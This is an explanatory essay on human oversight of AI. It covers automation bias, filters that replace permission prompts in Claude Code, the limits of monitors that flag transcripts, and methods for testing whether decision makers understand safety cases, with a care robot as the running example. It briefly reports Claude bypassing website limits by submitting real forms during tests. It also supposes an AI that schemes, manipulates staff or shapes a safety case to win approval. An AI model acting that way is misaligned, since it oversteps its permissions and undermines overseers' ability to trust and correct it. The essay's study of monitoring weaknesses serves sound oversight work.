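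This is good evidence that inattention explains a large part of the approval rate. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* adds that the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. But they worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own files. The test also doesn't measure how often Claude proposes something dangerous in normal use, so most of the requests that users approve may well be harmless.

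Human approval added very little to the filter. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the filter would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests that human attention is more useful when people review plans. Users may reject a plan simply because they want something else, but even then they have to compare it with what they want. If a care robot company asks an engineer to click "approve" on 200 rows of a hazard table, it can expect the engineer to give them the kind of attention that users give permission requests. The company might learn more by asking the engineer whether the AI has understood how an elderly person gets out of a chair, although nobody has compared the two approaches on hazard tables.

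### Why companies now review by exception

In review by exception, software checks everything and people look only at what it flags. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on three of its subscription plans would work this way by default from 14 August 2026. A filter checks each action and stops those that seem dangerous, and the user no longer approves the rest.

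Anthropic's main reason for using a filter is that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. According to 量子位, a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission requests switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands through automatically. Nearly half of those users had rules so broad that they allowed practically anything. Without a filter, they would probably have had no check at all.

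In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineering manager at one customer, the healthcare technology company Garner Health, also describes the tedium of maintaining lists of approved commands by hand. Anthropic's staff use auto mode too. The software developer Willison quotes them as saying that "almost every single person uses auto mode" there.

Volume is another reason. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August. If a person spent ten seconds on each, the company would need about 17,000 people working full time for a month. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues more generally that meetings, sign-offs and audits evolved to match the speed of human work, and that AI agents overwhelm them.

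Some evidence suggests that filters also do better than manual approval outside the laboratory. Anthropic rated the harm, from 0 to 10, in each of the sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not clearly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the filter. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did.

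The main objection is that the reviewer sees only what another system has flagged. At Anthropic, one system blocks dangerous actions before they take effect, and another examines transcripts afterwards. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. If 100 of the flagged transcripts contained a serious problem, people would read at most half of them, even if the software ranked them perfectly. They would also miss any problem in a transcript that the software had not flagged.

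Supporters can reply that human reviewers miss a lot too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as TokenFeed summarises it, reports that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the issues that human reviewers missed. This is a strong argument for adding an AI reviewer but a weaker one for removing the human reviewer, because it doesn't show how many issues Claude would have missed that people caught.

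To learn what a filter misses, a company has to examine work that the filter passed. Random samples catch common errors but often miss rare ones. If one unflagged entry in 5,000 contains a serious error, a reviewer who reads 500 has about a 10 percent chance of finding any. A company can better estimate what the filter misses by planting known errors before the filter runs, as it can to test its human reviewers. Deleting rows is an especially useful test, because a filter that judges rows one at a time can't detect that one is missing.

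### The automation collapse argument

AI companies also want AI to do research on AI safety, for example by inventing training methods that produce models people can trust. *Automation collapse*, an essay from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines how anyone could check the results. It compares three arrangements:

- People design the overall safety method and use AI to fill in details.
- AI designs the method, and people judge it only by testing the systems it produces.
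- AI designs the method, and people also read and check the reasoning behind it.

A good test result is reassuring only if the test would have exposed an unsafe system. Even if people rely on tests instead of understanding what the AI invented, somebody still needs a sound argument that the AI researcher, the setting it works in and the tests will together reveal an unsafe result. The second arrangement "collapses" into the first in the sense that anyone who has that argument has in effect written down a safety method and must defend it like any other human-written scheme.

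The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the care robot. Suppose an AI designs new software for releasing a person after a lift, and no engineer understands it. Even if the robot passes every test with the mannequin, the company still has to show that these tests would have revealed a dangerous release. It would have to show the same for software written by an engineer, so using AI saves design work but not the work of justifying the tests.

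The essay therefore calls for a safety case for the whole arrangement before the automated research begins. The safety case should cover known problems, such as a long series of steps that each look safe but are dangerous in combination, or human judges who make the same mistake every time they are asked. If the company can address these problems, the essay suggests that it also consider whether a less automated design would now work, because that would be easier to analyse and might need only a weaker model.

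Checking the AI's reasoning avoids the collapse, but it depends more on people's ability to follow that reasoning. One reader replied that this approach also requires first arguing that a person's acceptance of an AI-written explanation is good evidence that the explanation is right. The experiments on automation bias make this a serious concern.

The essay accepts that automated research could make progress much faster, and these concerns are not an argument against it. Review also takes less work where a test already has a good justification. If a program converts a hazard table into another format, engineers can establish once that comparing every cell would reveal a lost row, and then use that comparison for any converter an AI writes. Justifying a test is much harder for new kinds of AI system, which may fail in ways that nobody designed the test to detect.

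### How certified industries differ

A nuclear regulator can demand confidential evidence and refuse a licence, but outside reviewers of AI companies usually depend on what the company agrees to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

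Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR saw this evidence and could disclose that the redactions existed, but readers cannot check how well the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But even a regulator with legal powers may know too little, as the Federal Aviation Administration did about MCAS.

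Certified industries also have an established way to delay a product. A reactor can't start without a licence, even if the delay is expensive. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar for AI companies. They would adopt common limits on how capable their models become, and commit not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in one that Pachocki suggested, based on how well a model predicts text. Such a commitment would let a company's safety staff delay a model, but a company under pressure from competitors could abandon the commitment more easily than a nuclear operator could ignore its regulator.

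The harm from a missed error also differs. Anthropic's severity scale rates overwriting a temporary file as 0 and deleting records from a working database as 7. Developers can often undo a mistake near the bottom of the scale within minutes, so a filter that misses 11 percent of dangerous commands may still be reasonable for everyday programming. But AI companies' mistakes can also affect outsiders. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms on websites during tests and internal use.

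If the care robot's hazard table lacks a row for an owner who panics during a lift, the company may not find out until someone falls, and by then the same fault could be in 2,000 homes. The company can use review by exception for mistakes it can detect and reverse before the robot reaches anyone, such as a broken cross-reference, but not for the hazards of the lift.

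## Testing whether those who sign understand what they sign

Before the care robot goes into anyone's home, a director of the company has to sign that it is safe enough. The director probably wrote none of the safety case. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that the people who wrote it understood the robot, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is no longer a safe conclusion. Fast schedules leave less time for scrutiny, and AI can now produce a coherent argument that nobody at the company understands. Bloomfield adds that organisations lose understanding when they outsource work and when a generation of experts leaves.

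The Nimrod safety case shows that the conclusion was never entirely reliable. Even a good safety case is evidence only of what its writers understand, not of what the director who accepts the risk understands. Barrett and colleagues therefore want decision makers to state what they understand and take tests to support those statements. They developed the method for decisions about deploying the most advanced AI models, but they consider the problem relevant to any safety-critical system.

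### Why a person's own impression is unreliable

The company could simply ask the director, "Do you understand the safety case?" But people are poor judges of how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that you can explain how something works in more detail than you really can. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original experiment:

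1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
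5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The drop was about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation from two of the original studies. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. This is a problem for safety decisions because the director mostly needs to understand mechanisms, such as how the robot could let go of its owner too early.

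Expertise doesn't remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday devices. Seniority seems to matter less. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies with 607 people, in which power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

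AI may make people feel they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts meant to explain an AI's decisions. When they also had explanations written by a language model, their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and this was linked to greater trust in the AI. The explanations may have been good, but the ratings don't show whether people could use what they had read. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding will grow as information becomes easier to get, because people may feel they know whatever they could look up.

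Having to explain something makes people less confident in their understanding, but it doesn't show them where their gaps are. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain one thing and then rate their understanding of several. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, participants also reported knowing less about how snow forms. A director who struggles to explain the lift may therefore lose confidence in the whole safety case, including parts they understand well. Somebody else has to check the explanation to find out what is missing.

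### What counts as understanding

Bloomfield takes his definition of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He considers five features of her account important: understanding is an ability to use what one knows, its parts support each other, evidence ties it to the world, it can contain useful simplifications, and it remains open to revision.

Elgin describes understanding as a grasp of a topic and as "an adeptness in using the information one has" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *True Enough*). A director may know by heart that the robot must keep its arms in place until the owner has carried their own weight for a set time. A director who understands this requirement can also work out that if the owner leans on a walking frame, the frame carries part of the weight, so the robot may not let go when it should.

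Understanding must also be tied to evidence, because claims can fit together and still be wrong. Bloomfield, following Elgin, compares evidence to a swatch in a fabric catalogue, which can stand for a colour because it has that colour. A lifting test with the old gripper is not a sample of how the new one performs.

Finally, an account can be useful without being literally true. Astronomers calculate the paths of planets as if each planet were a single point. Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" and says they are "true enough" for a purpose. In *Replies* (Elgin, 2020), she explains that scientists know their models are inaccurate but may use them where the inaccuracy does not matter. In *True Enough* (Elgin, 2004), she argues that facts can still count against a theory that contains such simplifications, because the theory has testable consequences.

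A mannequin is true enough for testing how much weight the care robot's arms can hold, but not for predicting what a frightened person would do. Elgin also points out that two acceptable simplifications may not be acceptable together. Suppose one calculation treats the floor as level and another treats the person as motionless. The robot might have enough margin to cope with either a slight slope or a sudden movement, but still fall over if both happened at once.

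### The Understanding Basis

The engineers who know the robot best write the Understanding Basis, the document that justifies why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. They start from a safety case in Assurance 2.0 form and examine four things:

- whether the claims fit together and support the conclusion, even after people have tried to refute them
- whether the evidence is trustworthy and is about the right system
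- whether each simplification is true enough for this decision
- whether the safety case agrees with what people outside the project know, and whether the engineers can explain any differences.

An ordinary safety case already deals with much of the first two. Barrett and colleagues saw particular value in the other two. To check simplifications, they collect candidates from the safety case and decide whether each is true enough, a useful assumption or a defeater. An assumption may turn out to be true, whereas engineers already know that a felicitous falsehood is inaccurate. For the care robot, the result might look like this:

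| Statement in the safety case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For the strength of the arms, a person is a dead weight | True enough | People move, but the arms are strong enough to absorb a sudden pull |
| Owners will keep the robot connected to the internet for updates | Useful assumption | It may be true, and the company can check |
| A person with weight on both feet has found their balance | Defeater | The person may still be hanging on to the robot's arm |

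For the comparison with outside knowledge, the engineers might read guidance for hospital staff on moving patients. If the guidance called for two people in a situation that the robot handles alone, the engineers would have to explain why one robot is enough or change the design.

Barrett and colleagues also warn against a safety case that fits together too well. Its writers may have left out awkward facts, played down an expert's dissent, or defined the system so narrowly that the problem falls outside it. An engineer could make the care robot's safety case much tidier by classing it as "misuse" when an owner grabs the robot's arm, even though owners would still do so.

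### The Personal Understanding Statement

The director writes the Personal Understanding Statement. It has the form of a small safety case, with the top claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", based on the engineers' document. The director has to support this claim for four things:

- the safety argument, meaning why the evidence shows that the robot is safe enough
- the system in its setting, which includes the homes, the owners and their carers as well as the robot
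- the decision, including what it is for and what happens if it is wrong
- the choice of decision frame, meaning why the company is making this decision instead of an alternative.

A statement must meet the last item to pass. A director might understand everything about selling the robot to people who live alone but never have considered starting in care homes, where staff could step in. Barrett and colleagues would fail that director's statement, however good the rest of it was, because the director may have answered the wrong question.

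For each of the four, the director should show five abilities. Applied to the safety argument, they might mean this:

| Ability | What the director should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace the claim that the robot won't let go too early back to the evidence for it |
| Explain | Describe the argument to a carer in their own words |
| Predict | Work out which claims would weaken if the company fitted a new gripper |
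| Challenge | Think of a plausible reason why the argument could be wrong |
| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change if the lifting tests proved unreliable |

No director can do all this for every part of a robot, so the method distinguishes direct grasp from warranted deference. A director has direct grasp of a part of the argument if they can reconstruct and defend it themselves. Warranted deference means that the director can't do this, but knows what role the part plays and has good reasons to trust the people who understand it. The director must write those reasons down. "The battery team is very experienced" would be a weak reason, because it doesn't show that anybody has examined this battery.

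The director also keeps a register of what they don't understand. For each item, they record how well they understand it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on it. They can leave a gap if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, they must close the gap, defer with good reason to someone else, or not make the decision.

The statement should include even vague unease. The director should look for its cause and, if the unease remains, treat it as a defeater.

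### A statement for the care robot

Suppose the director has to decide whether to sell the robot to elderly people who live alone, including for lifts with no carer present. A short first draft could read:

> I understand enough to make this decision. I can explain how the robot could hurt someone during a lift and what is meant to prevent it. I have watched it work in four homes. For the risk of fire, I rely on an independent laboratory's report, which our engineers have checked. We considered starting in care homes, but the people who most need help getting up are those who live alone.

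The director then fills in the register:

| What I don't understand | How well I grasp it | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemistry of the battery cells | Its role only | No, only on whether a burning cell could set the home on fire | Record the gap and go on. The laboratory set a cell alight and the casing contained the fire |
| How the robot recognises that a person has found their balance | Partially | Yes | Do not approve lifts for people who are alone |

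The first gap is harmless because the laboratory tested the result that matters, and learning the chemistry wouldn't change the director's decision. It may stop being harmless if the supplier changes the cells, because the fire test would no longer apply. A director who understands the battery's role should be able to predict this.

The second gap contradicts the first sentence of the statement. The director can't defer to the engineers on this, because they have tested the release only with a mannequin, and nobody in the company knows how the robot would interpret a person who is standing but still clinging to its arm.

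The company could close this gap with trials in which volunteers wear a safety harness. Or it could sell the robot for fetching things and calling for help, with lifts switched off. The director would then need a revised statement, but that statement would no longer depend on how the robot recognises balance.

### The tests

Anyone could write such a statement without the understanding it describes, so the method includes tests. Bloomfield calls the principle behind them "designed friction", meaning deliberate pauses and demands for explanation that keep people from passively accepting a convincing document.

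The best evidence for such a test is the programming trial in which some participants had to explain AI-written code before they could use it. Sankaranarayanan reports that they needed 2.4 attempts on average to give an acceptable explanation. In 62 percent of the rejected attempts, they had only repeated their prompt or the names in the code. Of those who later repaired the program without AI, 64 percent said that having to explain the code was the only reason they knew where to look. But these were beginners explaining code they were about to use, and a director faces a much larger argument that other people have built.

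In one of the tests by Barrett and colleagues, the decision maker outlines the argument about oversight of the AI, unaided, to someone who doesn't know it, and passes if the listener can then restate it without a second explanation. In another, the decision maker describes the system and its setting without notes to a colleague from another branch, then answers questions for 15 minutes. The colleague must be able to restate the hazards and safeguards correctly, and the decision maker must not resort to answering "the case says so". For the care robot, a carer would be a good listener, because they would notice if the director had never thought about how people get out of a chair.

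Another test shows whether the decision maker can work without AI. They spend 90 minutes applying guide words such as "assumed" and "deferred" to the system description, much as a team does in a HAZOP, and looking for defeaters nobody has recorded. They pass if an expert judges at least two of them new and credible. For example, "assumed" might lead the care robot's director to ask whether owners really let go of the robot once they are standing.

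The decision maker also reads a plausible analysis that contains planted errors, a method the company may already use to check its reviewers. One version of this test has a single error, and another has two or three, but the reader isn't told how many. The second version is much harder to pass by luck. A director who notices half of such errors will find a single error half the time, but will find all three only about one time in eight.

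Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be especially important. An expert secretly prepares changes to the system, such as halving the number of people who oversee it, and the decision maker writes down what would follow from each before seeing the expert's answer. With six changes, the decision maker needs at least five correct or well-reasoned predictions to pass, and could not get them just by memorising the safety case.

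Some of the other tests are weaker because decision makers mark their own answers. For example, they describe how their decision would change if the AI had wider uses, then mark the description themselves. Someone who overestimates their understanding will probably overrate their answer too, so an expert should mark these tests as well.

### The trial on a robotics company

Barrett and colleagues tried the method over 12 weeks on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. Four team members played the experts and decision makers, with support from a team leader and Bloomfield, who had developed the method. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, an older Google model, to write software for the robots. The team had to consider ordinary mistakes as well as scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people it is supposed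 to serve.

They chose this model because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it, which they hoped to reuse, but they found that they couldn't. The safety case covered use inside Google, with Google's own oversight, and both its authors and outside reviewers had identified defeaters that remained unresolved. It also addressed severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

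The team then changed both the decision and the system. They first limited the agent to the product development team, then replaced the decision to deploy it with a less critical one, whether to invest in better safeguards and evidence for a later deployment decision. They also widened the system to include the robots themselves, so that physical safeguards could limit the harm if bad code got through.

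The team found other omissions when they compared their safety case with British guidance on insider risk, meaning harm caused by an organisation's own people. They had not considered that the AI might influence employees or help a malicious one gain access to data.

Writing the personal statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had helped to build. One wrote that they had no understanding of how the team had arrived at its safety target of 1 in 10,000, although the decision depended on it. Another felt uneasy because the argument seemed so complete, and noted that a good argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

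Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method can be applied and that it drove the engineering. The first conclusion is well supported for the Understanding Basis, though the team couldn't assess evidence that RobotCorp had not yet gathered. The second is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, and four people who spent 12 weeks looking for faults in a safety case would probably have improved it with other methods too. The people who judged the method were also the ones who had worked on it.

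The trial provides much less support for the personal statements. Each team member covered only one of the four things a decision maker must understand, so nobody produced a complete statement. With five abilities to test for each of the four, the team needed tests for 20 combinations but devised them for 19, leaving out the one for revising the safety argument. Above all, nobody took the tests, so it is unknown how many directors would pass or whether those who passed would make better decisions.

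### The trial on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The team tested whether the method also works under extreme uncertainty by applying it to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people, if built with current techniques, would cause human extinction, and they propose an international treaty to stop its development.

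The team divided the argument into four claims, all of which must hold: current techniques can produce such an AI, its goals would be incompatible with human survival, it would overpower human control, and the first failure would be final. The team then looked at the decision frame and saw that a government deciding whether to sign the treaty also needs reasons to think that a treaty is the best response and that the government must act now. The team found that the book argues these two points far less fully.

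They also looked for simplifications, such as the claim that AI becomes more capable as developers use more computing power and data. They judged this true enough of the past, but left open whether it would hold all the way to such an AI.

Most of the evidence concerns theories and analogies, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. Deference is also harder to justify, because a head of government can't consult anyone with experience of such an AI, whereas the care robot's director can rely on a laboratory that has burned the battery. The team only sketched this application and ran out of time before writing a personal statement. The sketch shows that the method can organise such an argument and expose its gaps, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

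### Cost and paperwork

Bloomfield acknowledges that future trials must examine the method's burdens as well as its benefits. Barrett and colleagues call the additions to a safety case relatively modest, but say that real understanding with real evidence would take much more effort than they had available.

The tests need not take long. For the care robot, the director might spend two days on the statement and the tests, and an expert might spend another two preparing and marking them. That time is justified for a decision that could put the same fault into thousands of homes, but not for approving a new charging cable. The Understanding Basis takes longer because engineers have to examine the whole argument. They can save some of this effort by starting early and dropping any line of argument once they find a serious defeater, as the RobotCorp team did.

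A stronger objection is that the method adds two documents to a process that already produces too many. The people responsible for the Nimrod could have filled in a Personal Understanding Statement as carelessly as the rest of the safety case. If the director's assistant copies last year's statement and changes the robot's name, the company has another signed document, but nobody there understands more than before.

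Barrett and colleagues want people to use the statement throughout a project instead of as a final sign-off. That would help, because a director who discovers the balance problem early can still ask for different tests. The company should also keep the statement to a page or two and use it to replace an existing summary. It could count how often a statement leads someone to delay, narrow or refuse an approval. If this never happens over several years, either every project was sound or the statements have become a formality.

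### Statements that AI could write

A language model could draft the care robot statement, with a believable tone and a touch of unease, in less than a minute. It could also write good answers to many of the tests. So a written statement, like a finished safety case, is poor evidence of what the director understands.

The company can avoid this by holding the important tests in person, without AI, and changing the questions each time. The director may still prepare with AI. A director who spends an evening having a chatbot challenge their explanation of the lift, and can answer a carer's questions the next day, has learned something useful. Preparing this way would be a problem only if the AI knew the questions in advance, because the director could then memorise the answers.

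Barrett and colleagues see another reason for such tests when the AI under assessment also helps prepare the safety case. The AI could make the argument too complicated for the decision maker to follow, or shape it to win acceptance. Testing the decision maker in person wouldn't reveal every manipulation, but it would make approval harder to get for an argument that nobody understands.

### Systems too large for one person

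A reactor or an airliner is too complicated for any one person to understand fully. Warranted deference, or justified trust in other people's judgment, is meant to solve this problem but can also hide it. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open how a chief executive without the relevant expertise could show that this trust is justified.

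At a minimum, each chain should end with a named person who claims to understand the part directly and has passed a test on it. The care robot's director would then have found out sooner that nobody could explain how the robot recognises balance.

Even if every chain ends properly, there may be no one who understands how the parts work together, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The director should therefore also rely on whoever traced the most serious failures from start to finish, and that person should take a test on those failures too.

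Some parts work in ways that no expert can explain. If the robot uses a neural network to recognise balance, the network's developers may know how they trained it but not why it decides that a particular person is standing. The company can still base its argument on tests with real people or on a simple safeguard, such as a handle that the owner must let go of before the arms withdraw. If it relies on the handle, the director would need to understand how the handle works and how it could fail, for instance when an owner lets go because their hand is weak.

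## Meeting the rules on human oversight and naming who answers

A director who understands the safety case still has to satisfy the law and an outside assessor on human oversight. The care robot's company uses AI in two places, and different rules apply to each. A neural network inside the robot detects whether a person has found their balance, and somebody may have to stop the robot when the network is wrong. In the office, a language model drafts the hazard table, and somebody has to notice what it left out. Oversight of one use doesn't cover the other. For example, a careful review of the hazard table doesn't help a carer who can't tell why the robot has frozen.

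### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has a rule on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

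- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it does
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Cutting the power to a walking robot would make it fall, so the company would have to design a stop button that makes the robot keep its balance and hold or lower the person. It would also have to find a suitable overseer. In a care home this could be a member of staff, but an owner with dementia who lives alone can't watch the robot for odd behaviour while holding on to its arms.

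The care robot's maker only has to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, awareness helped students resist false instructions but didn't help them notice what the aid had missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the maker can use the manual to warn against over-reliance, but it can't stop a care home from giving one night carer twelve robots to watch.

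The company has some time to prepare. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards and national authorities companies need were late. For a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

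The care robot belongs with the products. If the company sells it as a medical device, Article 14 could apply to it directly from August 2028. If the company sells it as machinery, Article 14 won't apply directly, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery to a separate list. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028.

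An AI system in the robot will count as high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and only if the product requires outside assessment. The amended Act defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers them. Software that chooses music for the owner doesn't meet this definition, but the balance network does, even if the company describes it as a convenience, because someone could fall when it fails.

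A transitional rule may tempt companies to rush models to market. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If a medical version of the care robot first went on sale in July 2028, the company could still sell it in 2032 without complying with Article 14. The company should do the oversight work anyway, because an owner's risk of falling doesn't depend on when the model was first sold.

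### EASA's levels of AI

European aviation rules also have to take account of the AI Act's requirements instead of applying Article 14 directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), distinguishes four levels of AI by how the system and its user share the work. The levels are for aviation, but similar examples for the care robot show how the human role changes:

| Level | What the AI does | Comparable use in the care robot |
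|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision | Software groups reports from the whole fleet for later study |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The robot tells a carer that the owner seems unsteady |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The robot lifts the owner while a carer watches and can stop it |
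| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | The robot lifts an owner who lives alone |

Level 3 is the newest part of EASA's technical guidance. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which covers operations where the user is remote or not present at all (EASA, 2026). Interested parties had until 12 August to comment.

EASA first went beyond concept papers in November 2025, when it proposed AI rules for systems that assist people or work with them. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency still had to respond to the public comments in September 2026. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

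EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is a good test for the care robot too. Suppose the company hires remote operators to supervise lifts by camera. An operator who needs five seconds to notice a problem and press a button can't prevent a fall that takes one second. The company could truthfully report that a person oversees every lift, even though only the robot could prevent such a fall.

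### How tool qualification works

Article 14 would not normally cover the language model in the office, because the model is neither part of the robot nor one of its safety components. Another duty in the AI Act does apply, requiring organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendments, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course on language models might satisfy this duty without showing that an engineer can find a missing hazard.

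Engineers in certified industries already use a procedure called tool qualification to establish how far they may rely on software that helps them develop a product. The effort required depends on what would happen if the software made a mistake.

For aircraft software, the procedure for qualifying tools is in DO-330, a 2011 standard. Its companion standard, DO-178C, requires qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 has five qualification levels, and the strictest are for tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, because they could insert an error. If the software is critical enough, the tool's developers must work almost as rigorously as the developers of the software itself. Tools that only check other work usually need the lowest level, which mainly requires the company to show that the tool meets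 the company's needs in its own setting. The level can rise if the company relies on a clean result from the tool to skip other checks.

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, the company first decides whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or leave one undetected. If so, it judges how likely another step is to prevent or catch the error. The tool needs no qualification if it can't affect safety, or if the company has high confidence that another step will prevent or catch its errors. Otherwise the company needs evidence, for example from testing the tool or examining how its makers developed it.

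Neither standard covers care robots, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose an AI writes the code that should limit the force in a robot's arm to 150 newtons. A second engineer, who hasn't seen the code, measures the force on a test rig. If the AI has typed 510 instead of 150, the engineer will see the error in the measurement, so the company doesn't have to rely on the AI for that number.

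Suppose the company uses software to check that every requirement has a test. The software reports that no tests are missing, and nobody repeats the check. If it has missed the requirement to keep the arms in place, the robot could go on sale without being tested for it. No later step is designed to catch the mistake, so the company has to establish beforehand that the software is reliable enough for this check.

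An AI-drafted hazard table doesn't fit either case exactly, because the same review catches some errors and not others. An engineer who reads the table may correct a wrong force limit but is much less likely to notice a missing row. The company also shouldn't assume that reading the existing rows gives high confidence of finding the errors in them. The workers Beck and colleagues tested missed most of the errors that took understanding to spot. A company should therefore measure how often its reviewers catch each kind of error before it claims that they would detect the tool's mistakes.

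Language models are also hard to qualify because qualification applies to a particular version of a tool and a particular use, and a supplier may update a model every few months. Some tasks are also hard to test. A company can test whether a tool correctly matches requirements to tests, but it can't write a complete list of correct answers for "find all the hazards".

### What the new standards may add

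EASA treats AI tools as a separate subject from AI in aircraft. Waller's presentation on the agency's plans, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists trustworthy AI tools as their own strand of work, alongside the rulemaking on AI systems.

A more general standard on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being drafted. It has an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The annex matters because the older procedures were written for conventional software, which gives the same output for the same input and has a specification to test against.

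Siddique criticises the draft for treating an AI's output as either correct or incorrect and then considering whether people can catch the errors. A hazard list can be correct in every row and still make an engineer less likely to think of what it omits. Such a list doesn't count as a malfunction, so a company could qualify the tool without examining its effect on the engineer. The draft may change before publication, but the criticism applies to any procedure that examines only the tool.

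### Qualifying the workflow

As a remedy, Siddique proposes qualifying the whole workflow, meaning the people, the software and the order of work. Two companies could use the same model and submit identical hazard tables. At one, engineers searched for hazards for three days and then had the AI format their list. At the other, the AI wrote the list and an engineer corrected the wording in an afternoon. An assessor who sees only the tables can't tell which company looked for hazards that might be missing.

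Siddique suggests that assessors ask three questions:

1. Which collaboration structure did the company use for each activity?
2. If the AI went first, is there evidence that it is good enough for this not to make the analysis worse?
3. Where did the safety claims come from, and what did people contribute besides editing?

For the care robot, the company might answer that an engineer and a carer listed the lifting hazards first, and that the AI went first only when matching requirements with tests. The second answer needs the most care. An assessor shouldn't accept Siddique's printed threshold, which is too low even with the paper's own assumed values. Comparing the AI with the company's engineers on an older product would give much better evidence.

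The third answer might be that 50 of the 70 hazards came from people and 20 from the AI. This is useful to know, but a larger human share isn't necessarily better. If the AI found 20 real hazards that the engineers had missed, the company should be glad to have them. An assessor has more reason to worry if all 70 came from the AI and the engineers changed only the spelling.

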